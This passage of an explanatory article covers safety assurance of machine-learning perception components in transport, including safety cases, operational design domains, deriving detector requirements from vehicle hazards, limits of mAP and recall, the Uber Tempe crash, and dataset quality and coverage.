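# Safety assurance of machine-learning models in transport: data quality, robustness, uncertainty and explainability as evidence

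## Machine-learning components in transport and why they need different safety evidence

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To have a computer recognise stop signs, developers collect many thousands of pictures, mark the stop signs in them, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust a mathematical function until its outputs agree with the marks, without anyone writing down what a stop sign looks like. Cars, trains, aircraft and ships increasingly carry software made this way. Much of it is for perception, which means turning signals from cameras, radar or lidar (ranging by laser) into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. An ML component is the part of a vehicle or traffic system whose behaviour comes from data, together with the data processing it needs to run.

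Some machine-learning components in transport can kill people when they fail. Before such a component goes into service, its makers have to show that the risk is acceptable, which is called safety assurance. Engineers have assured software for decades in areas such as railway signalling and flight controls. Their methods depend on a written design that other people can read, and a learned function has no such design.

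### What the components do

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical ML component, one that finds road signs for a car. Conventional code evens out the light in each video camera frame and resizes the image. The learned detector then draws a box around each object and labels it. Its output goes into a database that tracks where objects are and where they are heading, and a decision component uses this to set the brakes, accelerator and steering. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. The detector may also confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. If it labels a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, the car may obey a sign meant only for traffic leaving the motorway and stop on the main carriageway.

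Driverless trains already run on some metro lines, such as Nuremberg's, where the operator has considerable control over what gets onto the track. Operators lack that control on regional lines in open country, so the driver has to watch for hazards. According to Zeller (2025) in *safe.trAIn*, a talk on the German research project of that name, a perception system replacing the driver would have to detect people on the track and obstacles heavy enough to hurt passengers, such as trees, rocks, cars or other trains. Regional trains rarely encounter any of these, which makes it hard for developers to collect training images. *RailGoerl24* (2025), which presents a dataset from a rail test centre in Görlitz, notes that learning algorithms for this task need large amounts of annotated images of people in railway surroundings.

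The aircraft example, ACAS X, is a system that tells pilots how to manoeuvre when two aircraft risk colliding in mid-air. It takes its advice from tables that engineers calculated beforehand. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that these tables are hard to fit on current certified avionics hardware. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks (functions built from many layers of simple arithmetic units) to reproduce the tables in less memory. The reproduction is not exact, so a network on its own can give different advice from the table it replaces. One proposed remedy is a hybrid architecture that saves memory while keeping the advice correct. Engineers can compare the network's advice with every entry in the table, which makes it easier to check than a network that interprets photographs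 of railway lines, because no table lists the right answer for every possible photograph.

At sea, the corresponding task is keeping a lookout for other vessels, floating objects and people in the water. A learned detector that uses the ship's cameras can do part of this work, and Paterson and colleagues list hazard identification in autonomous shipping among the safety-related uses of ML. A small boat low among the waves with the sun behind it, for example, is hard to detect.

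### How engineers assure conventional software

In the conventional method, engineers first assess what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle and give each function a criticality level based on how bad the consequences would be. They then write requirements for the system, break these down into software requirements, design the software, and write the code, recording a link at every step from each new item to the one it came from. They test in the opposite direction, from single pieces of code up to the complete vehicle, and link each test to the requirement it checks. Aviation has a guideline for each layer: ARP4754A for systems, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for hardware. The railways have their own family of standards, built around EN 50126.

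A hypothetical requirement might be that the train shall brake when it exceeds the permitted speed by more than 5 km/h. An assessor can trace this requirement to the line of code that compares the two speeds and check that both are in the same unit. The assessor can then look up the tests at 4, 5 and 6 km/h over the limit. The assessor can also trace code back to requirements. A line that traces to no requirement is suspicious because it may do something nobody asked for.

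Nobody tested the train at 5.7 or 31 km/h over the limit, and nobody needs to, because the assessor has read the comparison and knows that it works the same way for every number. A few tests therefore support a belief about all the cases in between. This is also why standards of this type can do without a failure rate for software. They prescribe stricter methods as the possible harm grows, on the reasoning that code does not wear out and that a careful process leaves few mistakes in it.

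### Where the tracing stops

A learned function comes about differently. In supervised learning, the kind that most of the safety guidance deals with, the developer starts from a training set of n pairs,

T = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)},

where each x is an input, such as an image, and each y is the answer that counts as correct, usually a label from a human annotator. This answer is the ground truth. The developer assumes that some unknown function f connects them, so that y = f(x), and looks for a function h that comes close to f. Training does the looking. An algorithm computes a loss, which is a number measuring how far the outputs of h lie from the labels, and changes the parameters of h so that the loss falls. It repeats this a great many times. A single frame from a high-definition camera contains over six million values (1920 × 1080 pixels in three colours), which developers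 usually shrink first, and h may have millions of parameters of its own.

An assessor can read every parameter of a machine-learning model, but none of them stands for "stop sign" and none traces back to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft aviation guideline by two standards bodies, contrasts conventional engineering with data-driven engineering. In conventional engineering, humans design software that other humans can explain and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In data-driven engineering, humans cannot directly understand the model's design, and the machine-produced low-level design does not trace directly to the function's purpose. The contrast goes back to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a review of whether existing aerospace standards suit ML development.

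The problem starts earlier, with the requirement. "Detect any person on the track" leaves unclear how to treat a person lying down or a worker half hidden behind a signal box. A conventional software specification would have to settle such cases, but in ML the dataset settles them, so Paterson and colleagues treat the data as an encoding of the component's specification. If the training images contain nobody lying down, the specification is incomplete, and examining the finished model will not reveal the gap.

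It is also harder to extrapolate from tests. In the speed comparison, the assessor could read the code and generalise from three tests to every speed. But h can answer correctly on two photographs and still be wrong on a third that looks to a human like something in between. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) draw a stronger contrast in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*. They say that traditional software ensures correctness in every corner case (a rare input or combination of conditions), whereas a dataset cannot cover them all. This overstates the reliability of traditional software, which also has bugs in corner cases, but a reader of the code can at least find out which cases it distinguishes.

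Conventional assurance methods are still useful. The code that prepares the image is conventional, and so is the hardware. Even the trained model, once its parameters are frozen, is software that engineers can install and put under configuration control like any other. Conventional assurance can show that the computer carries out the model's arithmetic correctly, but other evidence is needed to show that the result is right about the pedestrian. Machine-learning guidance from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, makes a similar division. It keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and adds "learning assurance" for the layers that learn, with the emphasis on the data, the training and the verification of the result.

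Developers cannot check h by reading it, so they have to measure its performance. They cannot do this on the examples used to train it, because h may have done little more than memorise them. They therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training data to adjust the model's parameters, and the validation data to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as its size. They keep the test data unused until the end, then use them to estimate performance on new inputs. If a team changes the model after seeing its test score and then tests again on the same data, it has begun to fit the model to the test data, and the estimate becomes less reliable. Paterson and colleagues use the names development data, internal test data and verification data for their own division. "Validation" also has a different meaning in safety engineering, where it refers to checking that a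 finished system serves its purpose.

### The operating conditions and the failures that are not faults

A test score holds for the conditions that the test data represent, so someone has to specify the conditions the vehicle will face. This specification, the operational design domain (ODD), covers the places, weather, light, traffic and speeds in which the system should work. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe the ODD as the basis for the system's requirements, tests and safety case. They point out that fog and heavy rain matter a great deal for a regional train but generally not at all for an autonomous vehicle inside a factory building. In aviation, EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and uses "ODD" for a description at the level of the ML component, with the extra detail needed to guide data selection.

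A system can fail inside its ODD without anything being broken. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian in fog because its detector missed them. A light sensor in the camera may have lost sensitivity, which is a hardware fault, or a programmer's mistake may have put data packets in the wrong order, which is a coding error. The older road standard, ISO 26262, covers both. It is also possible that every part worked as built, but the learned function did not pick out a grey figure against a grey background. This is a functional insufficiency. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind, whether the performance or the specification is insufficient.

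These failures need different remedies. A workshop can replace a worn sensor, and a programmer can correct a faulty line of code. When the model misses the grey figure in fog, neither fix applies. The makers can instead gather more images of fog, add a radar, have the car slow down when visibility drops, or exclude fog from the operational design domain (ODD).

Some failures have both kinds of cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of failures in outward-looking sensors, gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside, where a hardware fault and an environmental limit together cause the failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to the split itself, partly because engineers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and partly because ISO 26262 offers no evident way to validate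 a safety concept when the sensors are noisy. These are fair criticisms of how the two standards fit together, but they don't change the fact that a camera with no faults can be useless in fog.

A current American investigation appears to involve a functional insufficiency, though NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, does not use that term. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not detect what was impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The alleged defect is the failure to notice the degraded view and warn the driver.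 NHTSA was still collecting information in July 2026, when it asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for, among many other things, detection distances in fog, smoke and direct sunlight. The investigation could still find a coding error, but nothing made public so far points to a broken camera, and glare is a common driving condition.

### The safety case and the kinds of evidence

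A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it (test reports, analyses and review records), and an argument explaining why that evidence supports the claim. Safety cases are much older than ML; the nuclear industry and air traffic control have long required them.

The top claim in Paterson and colleagues' safety case for the road-sign detector is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Nobody can check that directly, so the argument breaks it into smaller claims: that the requirements on the model are a valid translation of those on the component, that the model meets them, and that it still meets them once installed in the car. The argument keeps dividing these claims until a piece of evidence can settle each one. The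 safety case also states its assumptions, such as that the earlier analysis of the vehicle identified the right requirements. If that assumption is false, the car may be dangerous even if every test result is correct.

Developers of machine-learning components have plenty of metrics, but the argument linking those metrics to safety requirements tends to be weak. In a talk, Zeller asks "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" about machine-learning metrics and thresholds, on a slide that shows them opposite the safety requirements.

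Most of it is evidence for one claim, that the model will perform well enough on inputs it has not met. If developers could test on an enormous sample drawn fairly from the vehicle's future, they would need little else. They can't. The dangerous situations are rare, and nobody can photograph next winter. So they support the claim from several sides:

- Data quality: do the examples cover the ODD, and are their labels correct?
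- Robustness: does performance stay acceptable in bad weather, with a faulty sensor, in rare scenes or under attack?
- Uncertainty: when the model attaches a confidence to its output, does that number indicate how likely the output is to be right?
- Explainability: can a person find out how the model reached its output, and whether it did so on grounds that will hold elsewhere?

This grouping comes from the safe.trAIn project, which developed a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. Zeller and colleagues listed the four in 2023, calling the last "transparency/explainability", and Zeller and Schnitzer repeated them two years later. The division is only a convenient one. The project also used a list of 22 AI safety concerns (AI-specific underlying issues that may harm safety, such as wrong labels), and Zeller's talk arranges the safety case under five pillars,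 including architectural redundancy and monitoring in operation.

Other sectors divide the subject differently. The road specification ISO/PAS 8800 organises it by phase of work: choosing the AI approach and designing the system, specifying and collecting data, analysing safety, and verifying and validating the result. EASA uses four "building blocks", one of which, AI assurance, covers data, generalisation and robustness. It splits explainability between two blocks, placing the explanations that developers and accident investigators need under AI assurance and those that pilots and controllers need under human factors. Uncertainty has no block of its own, but the risk mitigation block addresses the risk that remains when a model is still partly opaque.

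The categories also overlap. A dataset with no fog has a data-quality gap, which may show up in a later test as poor robustness, and again as misplaced confidence if the model classifies the track as clear in fog with a score of 0.98. These findings share one cause, so an assessor who treats them as separate counts it three times.

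## From a vehicle hazard to a measurable requirement on the model

A test score is evidence of safety only if someone has worked out what score the vehicle needs. The derivation starts from a hazard, such as a car entering a junction at speed because it missed a stop sign, and ends in a measurable condition on the model, called an ML safety requirement. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that safety cases tend to skip the steps in between. One template they reviewed offers two sample claims: that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template does not explain why that detection rate would keep crashes within that limit.

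### The stop-sign example

Hawkins (2025) works through the steps for a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. BSI, the British national standards body, published the work to show how engineers might apply the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800.

Safety engineers first analyse the vehicle under ISO 26262 and decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure, but if the limit were 0.01 misses per 1,000 miles and the vehicle met 200 stop signs over that distance, it could miss at most one sign in 20,000.

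The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches. The detector checks every frame, and the decision component acts once enough frames contain a detection, so the system architect has to specify how many are needed per sign. These frames must come early enough for the car to stop without harsh braking, which depends on its top speed and how well it brakes on a bad road. Hawkins uses such considerations to derive the requirement that the detector must detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign exists within 80 metres.

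A car that stops for a sign that isn't there risks a collision from behind. Hawkins therefore adds that, where no sign exists, the component shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that the component must give no detection in more than 99% of such frames, but it could also forbid only false detections with a confidence above 99%. Even on the first reading, a camera taking 30 frames a second could produce a false stop sign roughly every three seconds, which the decision component would have to ignore. The component must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

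Hawkins then turns this into a condition that a machine-learning team can test. The detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1, must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration of the sign (up to 50%) and damage to it. Each range has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins does not say whether the detector must reach 0.90 in every combination or only on average. If the average is enough, a detector could do very badly on half-hidden signs in dark, foggy conditions and still pass.

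### Precision, recall and overlap

The detector gives every box it draws a confidence as well as a label. Scoring it requires a rule for when a box is close enough to the one a human annotator drew. The usual rule is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the side, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. Whether that counts as a hit depends on the threshold. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) cites a public benchmark that sets the threshold at 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, so the shifted box would be a hit for a pedestrian but a miss for a car.

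Developers then count the hits (true positives, TP), the false boxes (false positives, FP) and the missed objects (false negatives, FN):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are real signs. A developer can trade one for the other by changing the confidence threshold above which a box counts. Lowering this threshold usually produces more false detections as well as finding more real signs. Average precision (AP) condenses the trade-off into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies. mAP is the mean of AP over all object classes, and some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds. For stop signs alone, there is only one class to average. Hawkins's requirement doesn't specify an IoU threshold, so 0.90 is not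 a definite standard until someone chooses one.

### What a score of 0.90 can hide

A detector might find 90% of stop signs, never draw a false box, and miss the other 10% even at the lowest confidence threshold. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so its AP would be 0.90 and it would pass. If the test images show signs within 80 metres, it would miss 10% of them, twice what the 95% requirement allows.

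The score also doesn't depend on which signs the detector misses. For example, two hypothetical detectors are tested on the same 1,000 images of signs, and neither draws any false boxes.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed distant signs (of 800) | 100 | 0 |
| Missed nearby signs (of 200) | 0 | 100 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Detector A misses distant signs, but it will probably find them a second or two later, as the car gets closer. Detector B misses half the signs the car is about to reach.

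A real detector's miss rate can also vary widely with a pedestrian's height in the image and how much of the person is hidden. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) reports an experimental detector's log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. For those in plain view, it was 47% at heights of 50 to 75 pixels, which usually means the person is far away, and 8% at 100 to 200 pixels. In the tallest group, at 400 to 600 pixels, pedestrians would be close to the car. The rate there was 11% for those in plain view and 31% for those more than three quarters hidden.

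Position raises a different problem because the safety requirement is in metres and IoU has no units. Suppose the detector draws a box centred on the sign but 29% too small in height and width. The IoU is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, which many benchmarks accept. If the car judges distance by apparent size, a sign 40 metres away will seem 56 metres away. Hawkins asks developers to calculate distances from the images and show that a box that fails on IoU also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. Safety requires the converse, that every box that breaks the limit also fails on IoU.

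Hawkins does warn that a composite score is only usable if developers understand how it combines the underlying measures. Salay and colleagues would avoid generic scores here altogether. Their method bounds the probability of a crash caused by misperception with a sum over driving scenarios:

P(crash) ≤ Σᵢ P(crash | Sᵢ, Mᵢ) · P(Mᵢ | Sᵢ) · P(Sᵢ) + residual

Sᵢ is a scenario in which a wrong move would cause a crash, such as waiting to turn left across traffic, and Mᵢ is a pattern of misperceptions that would bring about the wrong move. The residual covers whatever the list of scenarios leaves out. A better detector mainly lowers the middle factor, so its developers should measure that factor. They do this by counting only the errors that belong to a hazardous pattern, such as vehicles missed within 20 metres. Detectors A and B would have very different counts. This method takes much more analysis,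 because someone has to work out the patterns for each scenario.

### Misses that come in runs

The 95% requirement has a weakness of its own. A car at a steady 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, during which a camera taking 30 frames a second films the sign about 170 times. The requirement allows around nine misses. If each frame fails independently of the others, the probability that ten particular frames in a row all fail is

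0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³,

or one in ten trillion. A run of ten could start at any of some 160 frames, but that only raises the risk for the whole approach to less than two in 100 billion.

Now suppose that hedges half cover one stop sign in twenty, and that the detector misses those signs in every frame but detects the others in every frame. It still misses the sign in 5% of frames, so it meets the requirement. But at 200 signs per 1,000 miles, it misses ten signs completely, a thousand times the limit assumed earlier.

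Real errors fall somewhere between these extremes. Salay and colleagues give an example of each kind, for a car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle and therefore its speed. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame. Errors caused by the way the other vehicle's surface reflects keep recurring because the surface stays the same. Independence looks like an optimistic assumption even for rain, since a drop on the lens can stay there for seconds.

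Piazzoni and colleagues examined the effect in simulation. They bypassed the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and gave its decision software the true positions of surrounding traffic with some objects deleted. In one set of tests, the simulated car had to follow another vehicle to a red light while the researchers varied how often that vehicle disappeared from the data and for how long. They argue that losing track of an object for one long stretch may matter more than the average error over the same period, and recall reflects only the average.

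A requirement can limit runs of consecutive misses directly. In a scenario with a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes tracking software that drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and calculates that five more lead to a crash, so the event to limit is a run of 14 misses. Gauerhof and colleagues require that the detector miss no pedestrian in more than one frame in five. As a rate, this is looser than 5%, but it applies to each pedestrian separately, so a detector that misses the same person in every frame fails however well it detects everyone else. The labels in their dataset allow each pedestrian to be followed from frame to frame, but they had no access to a processing pipeline that could produce the evidence, so they left open whether their detector complied.

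### Who chooses the numbers

Hawkins names the considerations behind 95% and 80 metres but doesn't show the calculation. Gauerhof and colleagues show more of theirs. They want the car to identify pedestrians at 50 metres because, they say, a car doing 60 km/h and losing 20 km/h per second on a damp road needs about 50 metres to stop. Steady braking at that rate takes three seconds and only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would give the system a sensible 1.5 seconds to decide and start braking, but they don't say that this is the purpose. They justify their limit of 50 centimetres on position errors only with an assessment that it leaves a sufficient safety margin.

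The standards give more guidance on rating the seriousness of a hazard than on setting the score a model needs. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. These ratings determine the hazard's criticality level, called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply this procedure to perception networks in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. For a network that fails in unfamiliar conditions, the resulting safety goal is to ensure "reliable detection and classification" in diverse and previously unseen scenarios. No one can test a model against this goal until "reliable" has a numerical definition.

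*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) makes safety engineers responsible for selecting the scenarios and then defining, documenting and communicating the performance requirements. It treats how finely to break down an indicator as a design decision. Experts also set thresholds in the safe.trAIn rail project. Expert judgement is acceptable, but a safety case should label it as such, because a figure like 95% looks calculated.

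### When the requirement leaves out a case

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of what the system recorded.

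Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph. Over the next four seconds, the system switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. At different times it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. The designers had also not programmed the system to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. It could infer a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

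The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The car covered about 19 metres in that second and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The delay was meant to manage false detections, the hazard behind Hawkins's second requirement, but it left only 0.2 seconds to respond to a real emergency.

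The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators for this case, but the software's designers had left it out.

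After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere and would keep an object's history when its label changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version correctly classified the woman at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

Testing against written requirements is a poor way to find such an omission, because engineers derive the tests from the same requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, which is reasonable in a worked example but on a real road would repeat the gap in Uber's design. Salay and colleagues do include omitted cases in their sum, as a residual. They suggest estimating it from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes,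 leaving 0.6%. As they acknowledge, this assumes that data on crashes caused by humans apply to automated vehicles. The Tempe crash gives reason to doubt that, because Uber's system discarded the record of where a woman had been walking when it reclassified her as a bicycle, an error a human driver would be unlikely to make.

Railways face a similar gap. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, showed 33 train drivers images of possible obstacles and asked them to explain how they judged the risk of collision. The drivers reasoned about people's actions and states of mind, as well as what and where they were. A system that correctly reports all forty passengers on a platform would meet a requirement to detect every person near the track, but its report would not indicate whether one of them is about to step off.

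### How industry writes these requirements

Engineers who do this work describe much the same difficulties. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. One described starting from a top-level goal, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, and dividing it among the parts of the system. Interviewees found it especially hard to extend this breakdown to the machine-learning components, and harder still to extend it to the data and its labels. One asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision were only 50%. The interviewees could not reveal their companies' targets for confidentiality reasons, so we cannot tell from the study whether those targets are better justified than the published ones.

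Some clients set precise requirements for labelling accuracy but supply data that make those requirements impossible to meet. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), based on 19 interviews at companies and research organisations, traces how flawed labelling requirements later degrade the perception system's performance.

One engineer whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed gets "reasonable requirements" for each component by running several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that all of them are very unlikely to miss the same pedestrian. If three channels each miss 5% of pedestrians independently, all three miss only one pedestrian in 8,000. But a parked van can hide a child from both the camera and the lidar, and multiplying the three rates then greatly underestimates how often all three channels miss.

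The most recent interviews suggest that the requirements also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, spoke to 16 practitioners and researchers between March and June 2025. Teams retrain their models faster than they revise the documents, so the written thresholds no longer match what the model does, and a validation backlog builds up. Like the 2023 study, this one is small and draws mainly on the Swedish car industry, so it shows that these problems occur but not how common they are.

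Two of its interviewees described different ways of judging a new model. A machine-learning engineer mainly required that any regression be "justified by an improvement somewhere else". A team that tracks only mAP may not notice this trade-off, because a retrained detector can miss more half-hidden signs nearby, find more distant ones and keep its mAP of 0.90. The other interviewee, a solution architect, described calculating accuracy for each scenario and taking the worst result.

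## Data quality: whether the datasets represent the operating conditions

Calculating accuracy for each scenario and taking the worst result only works if the test set has enough images of every scenario. If it has only three photographs of stop signs in heavy rain, the accuracy for that scenario is very unreliable, and if it has none, the accuracy can't be calculated. If the training set lacks these images, the model has no examples of the scenario to learn from. Developers therefore have to compare both datasets with the operational design domain (ODD).

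### Four properties of a dataset

Hawkins sets requirements for four properties of the data behind the stop-sign detector. Relevance is how closely the data resemble what the component will receive from the vehicle's sensors on the roads where it will drive. Accuracy is whether the labels and bounding boxes are correct. Balance concerns the number of examples in each class, and completeness is whether the data cover all the conditions in which the detector must work. In the example, the developers collected about 52,000 images of 43 classes of traffic sign on German roads, but the car will drive in the UK.

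| Property | Requirement | Check | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's own camera, and every sign is one found on UK roads | Compare the two cameras; look for foreign signs | A different camera; some signs that the UK does not use |
| Accuracy | Each box encloses the whole sign, including any hidden part | Train the annotators; re-examine a random sample of boxes | Human error, especially on partly hidden signs |
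| Balance | Equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Count the images in each class | Too few wildlife warnings, too many speed limits |
| Completeness | Samples of each viable combination of conditions | Count the images for each condition | Too little heavy rain |

The developers accept the camera because it has the same resolution and comparable performance. They remove the foreign signs and surplus speed-limit signs, merge the wildlife warnings into one class and add artificial images of heavy rain.

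Some of these repairs leave gaps. Deleting German signs doesn't supply the British ones that Germany lacks. Some signs also exist in both countries but look different. The German give-way sign is an empty triangle, while the British one contains words. British signs mostly stand on the left of the road, so the backgrounds differ too. Merging the wildlife warnings gives the new class enough images, but the requirement was for equal numbers of each sign. The merger is harmless if the car reacts to deer and cattle warnings in the same way, which someone should check.

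### Representativeness

A dataset can be balanced without being representative, because a balanced set has the same number of examples of every class, however rare the class is on the road. EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024), the agency's guidance on machine learning in aviation, defines representativeness as independent sampling from the input space according to the right distribution. It suggests standard statistical tests for simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness.

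Suppose that 2% of driving on the intended roads takes place in fog. A representative test set of 10,000 images would then contain about 200 foggy ones. If it contains only 50, developers can apply the chi-square test, which takes each difference between an actual and an expected count, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

(50 − 200)² / 200 + (9,950 − 9,800)² / 9,800 ≈ 115.

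In a fair sample, this number would exceed 3.84 by chance only one time in twenty, so this set has too little fog. But a set with 200 foggy images would pass the test even if all 200 came from one motorway on one morning.

EASA acknowledges that such quantities may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. It describes one alternative, a function that returns the probability that a dataset comes from the right distribution. Developers check this function on datasets that do and don't come from that distribution, so they still need some data that they already know to be representative.

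Representativeness also conflicts with the need for rare cases. If fog makes up 2% of the training images, the detector may learn little about it, so developers add more. Suppose they do the same to the test set until half its signs are in fog, and the detector misses 20% of those and 2% of the rest. The average miss rate on the test set is 11%. Weighted by how often fog occurs on the road, it is

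0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 2% ≈ 2.4%.

Quoting either figure alone would hide the 20%. Hawkins likewise advises against balancing the verification data the way developers balance the development data.

### EASA's data-management objectives

EASA expects applicants to write down their data quality requirements before collecting data, including where the data come from, how annotators should label them and how independent the datasets must be. Seven numbered data-management objectives then cover the data through the project. The applicant collects data in accordance with the ODD, makes sure the labels meet the requirements, defines and documents each step of cleaning and transformation, and divides the data into training, validation and test sets. The last objective is to verify the data throughout.

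EASA lists several kinds of error to look for. Some come from the sensors, for example when the design team used a different camera from the one in service. Others come from relying on a single data source, careless annotation, or people and tools that delete supposed outliers while cleaning the data.

Traceability means that the applicant can follow every item in a dataset back to its source through all intermediate versions, and can reproduce each operation along the way. Suppose a team discovers that a camera was out of focus on 3 May. By then, the team may have cropped, brightened and mirrored that day's images and spread them over three datasets, and without traceability it can't find them all.

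For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the training and validation sets. The test set should ideally consist of real data, supplemented where appropriate with synthetic data, such as at the edge of an aircraft's flight envelope. EASA makes an exception for a network that imitates an existing model, which may be tested entirely on data from that model. EASA may also accept some overlap between the datasets in low-criticality applications.

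### Counting the combinations

Under Hawkins's completeness requirement, the dataset must include samples of "each viable combination" of the six conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three, which gives the 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). The requirement applies to all 43 classes, so the dataset would need to cover 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 combinations of class and conditions, more than its 52,000 images. Stop signs alone have the same problem, since the average class has about 1,200 images, too few for even one image of each of the 1,728 combinations.

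Some of these combinations are impossible. For example, if all glare comes from the sun, there is none in the dark. Leaving out those cases removes 432 combinations per class, but 55,728 cells remain over the 43 classes, which is still more than the number of images. Developers can exclude more, but they should justify each exclusion, because it is easy to call a difficult combination impossible. They might exclude bright sun in heavy fog, for instance, even though low sun through morning mist is common.

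EASA describes a general version of this count. The applicant divides the range of each operating parameter into intervals, which splits the input space into multidimensional boxes, and counts the data points in each box. The result depends heavily on the width of the intervals. Doubling the number of levels for all six of Hawkins's conditions would multiply the number of boxes by 64 (2⁶).

The usual compromise is pairwise coverage, a method from software testing. The dataset must contain every pair of levels from any two conditions, such as heavy rain with a severely damaged sign, but not every full combination. Hawkins's six conditions have 183 such pairs, and each image covers 15 of them because it has a level for every condition. The dataset needs at least 16 images, because rain and fog alone form 16 pairs, and about 20 well-chosen images are enough. If sign class counts as a seventh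 variable, the minimum rises to 43 × 4 = 172 images.

A dataset can cover every pair of conditions and still miss combinations of three. It could contain a half-hidden sign in fog, a foggy scene in the dark and a half-hidden sign in the dark, but no half-hidden sign in fog and darkness. The six conditions form 847 three-way combinations, and 20 images can cover at most 400 of them. This gap matters in Hawkins's example, where the team talks to domain experts and then adds images that are particularly hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems. The one it mentions combines fog, an obscured sign and low light.

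Software testers can often accept the gap because many bugs appear when just one or two settings have particular values. We have less reason to expect this of a detector, since fog, darkness and a hedge may each reduce contrast slightly but together leave too little for detection. Pairwise coverage also does not cover conditions missing from the list, such as snow in Hawkins's simplified list, and one image per pair is far too few to estimate a miss rate.

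### Wrong labels

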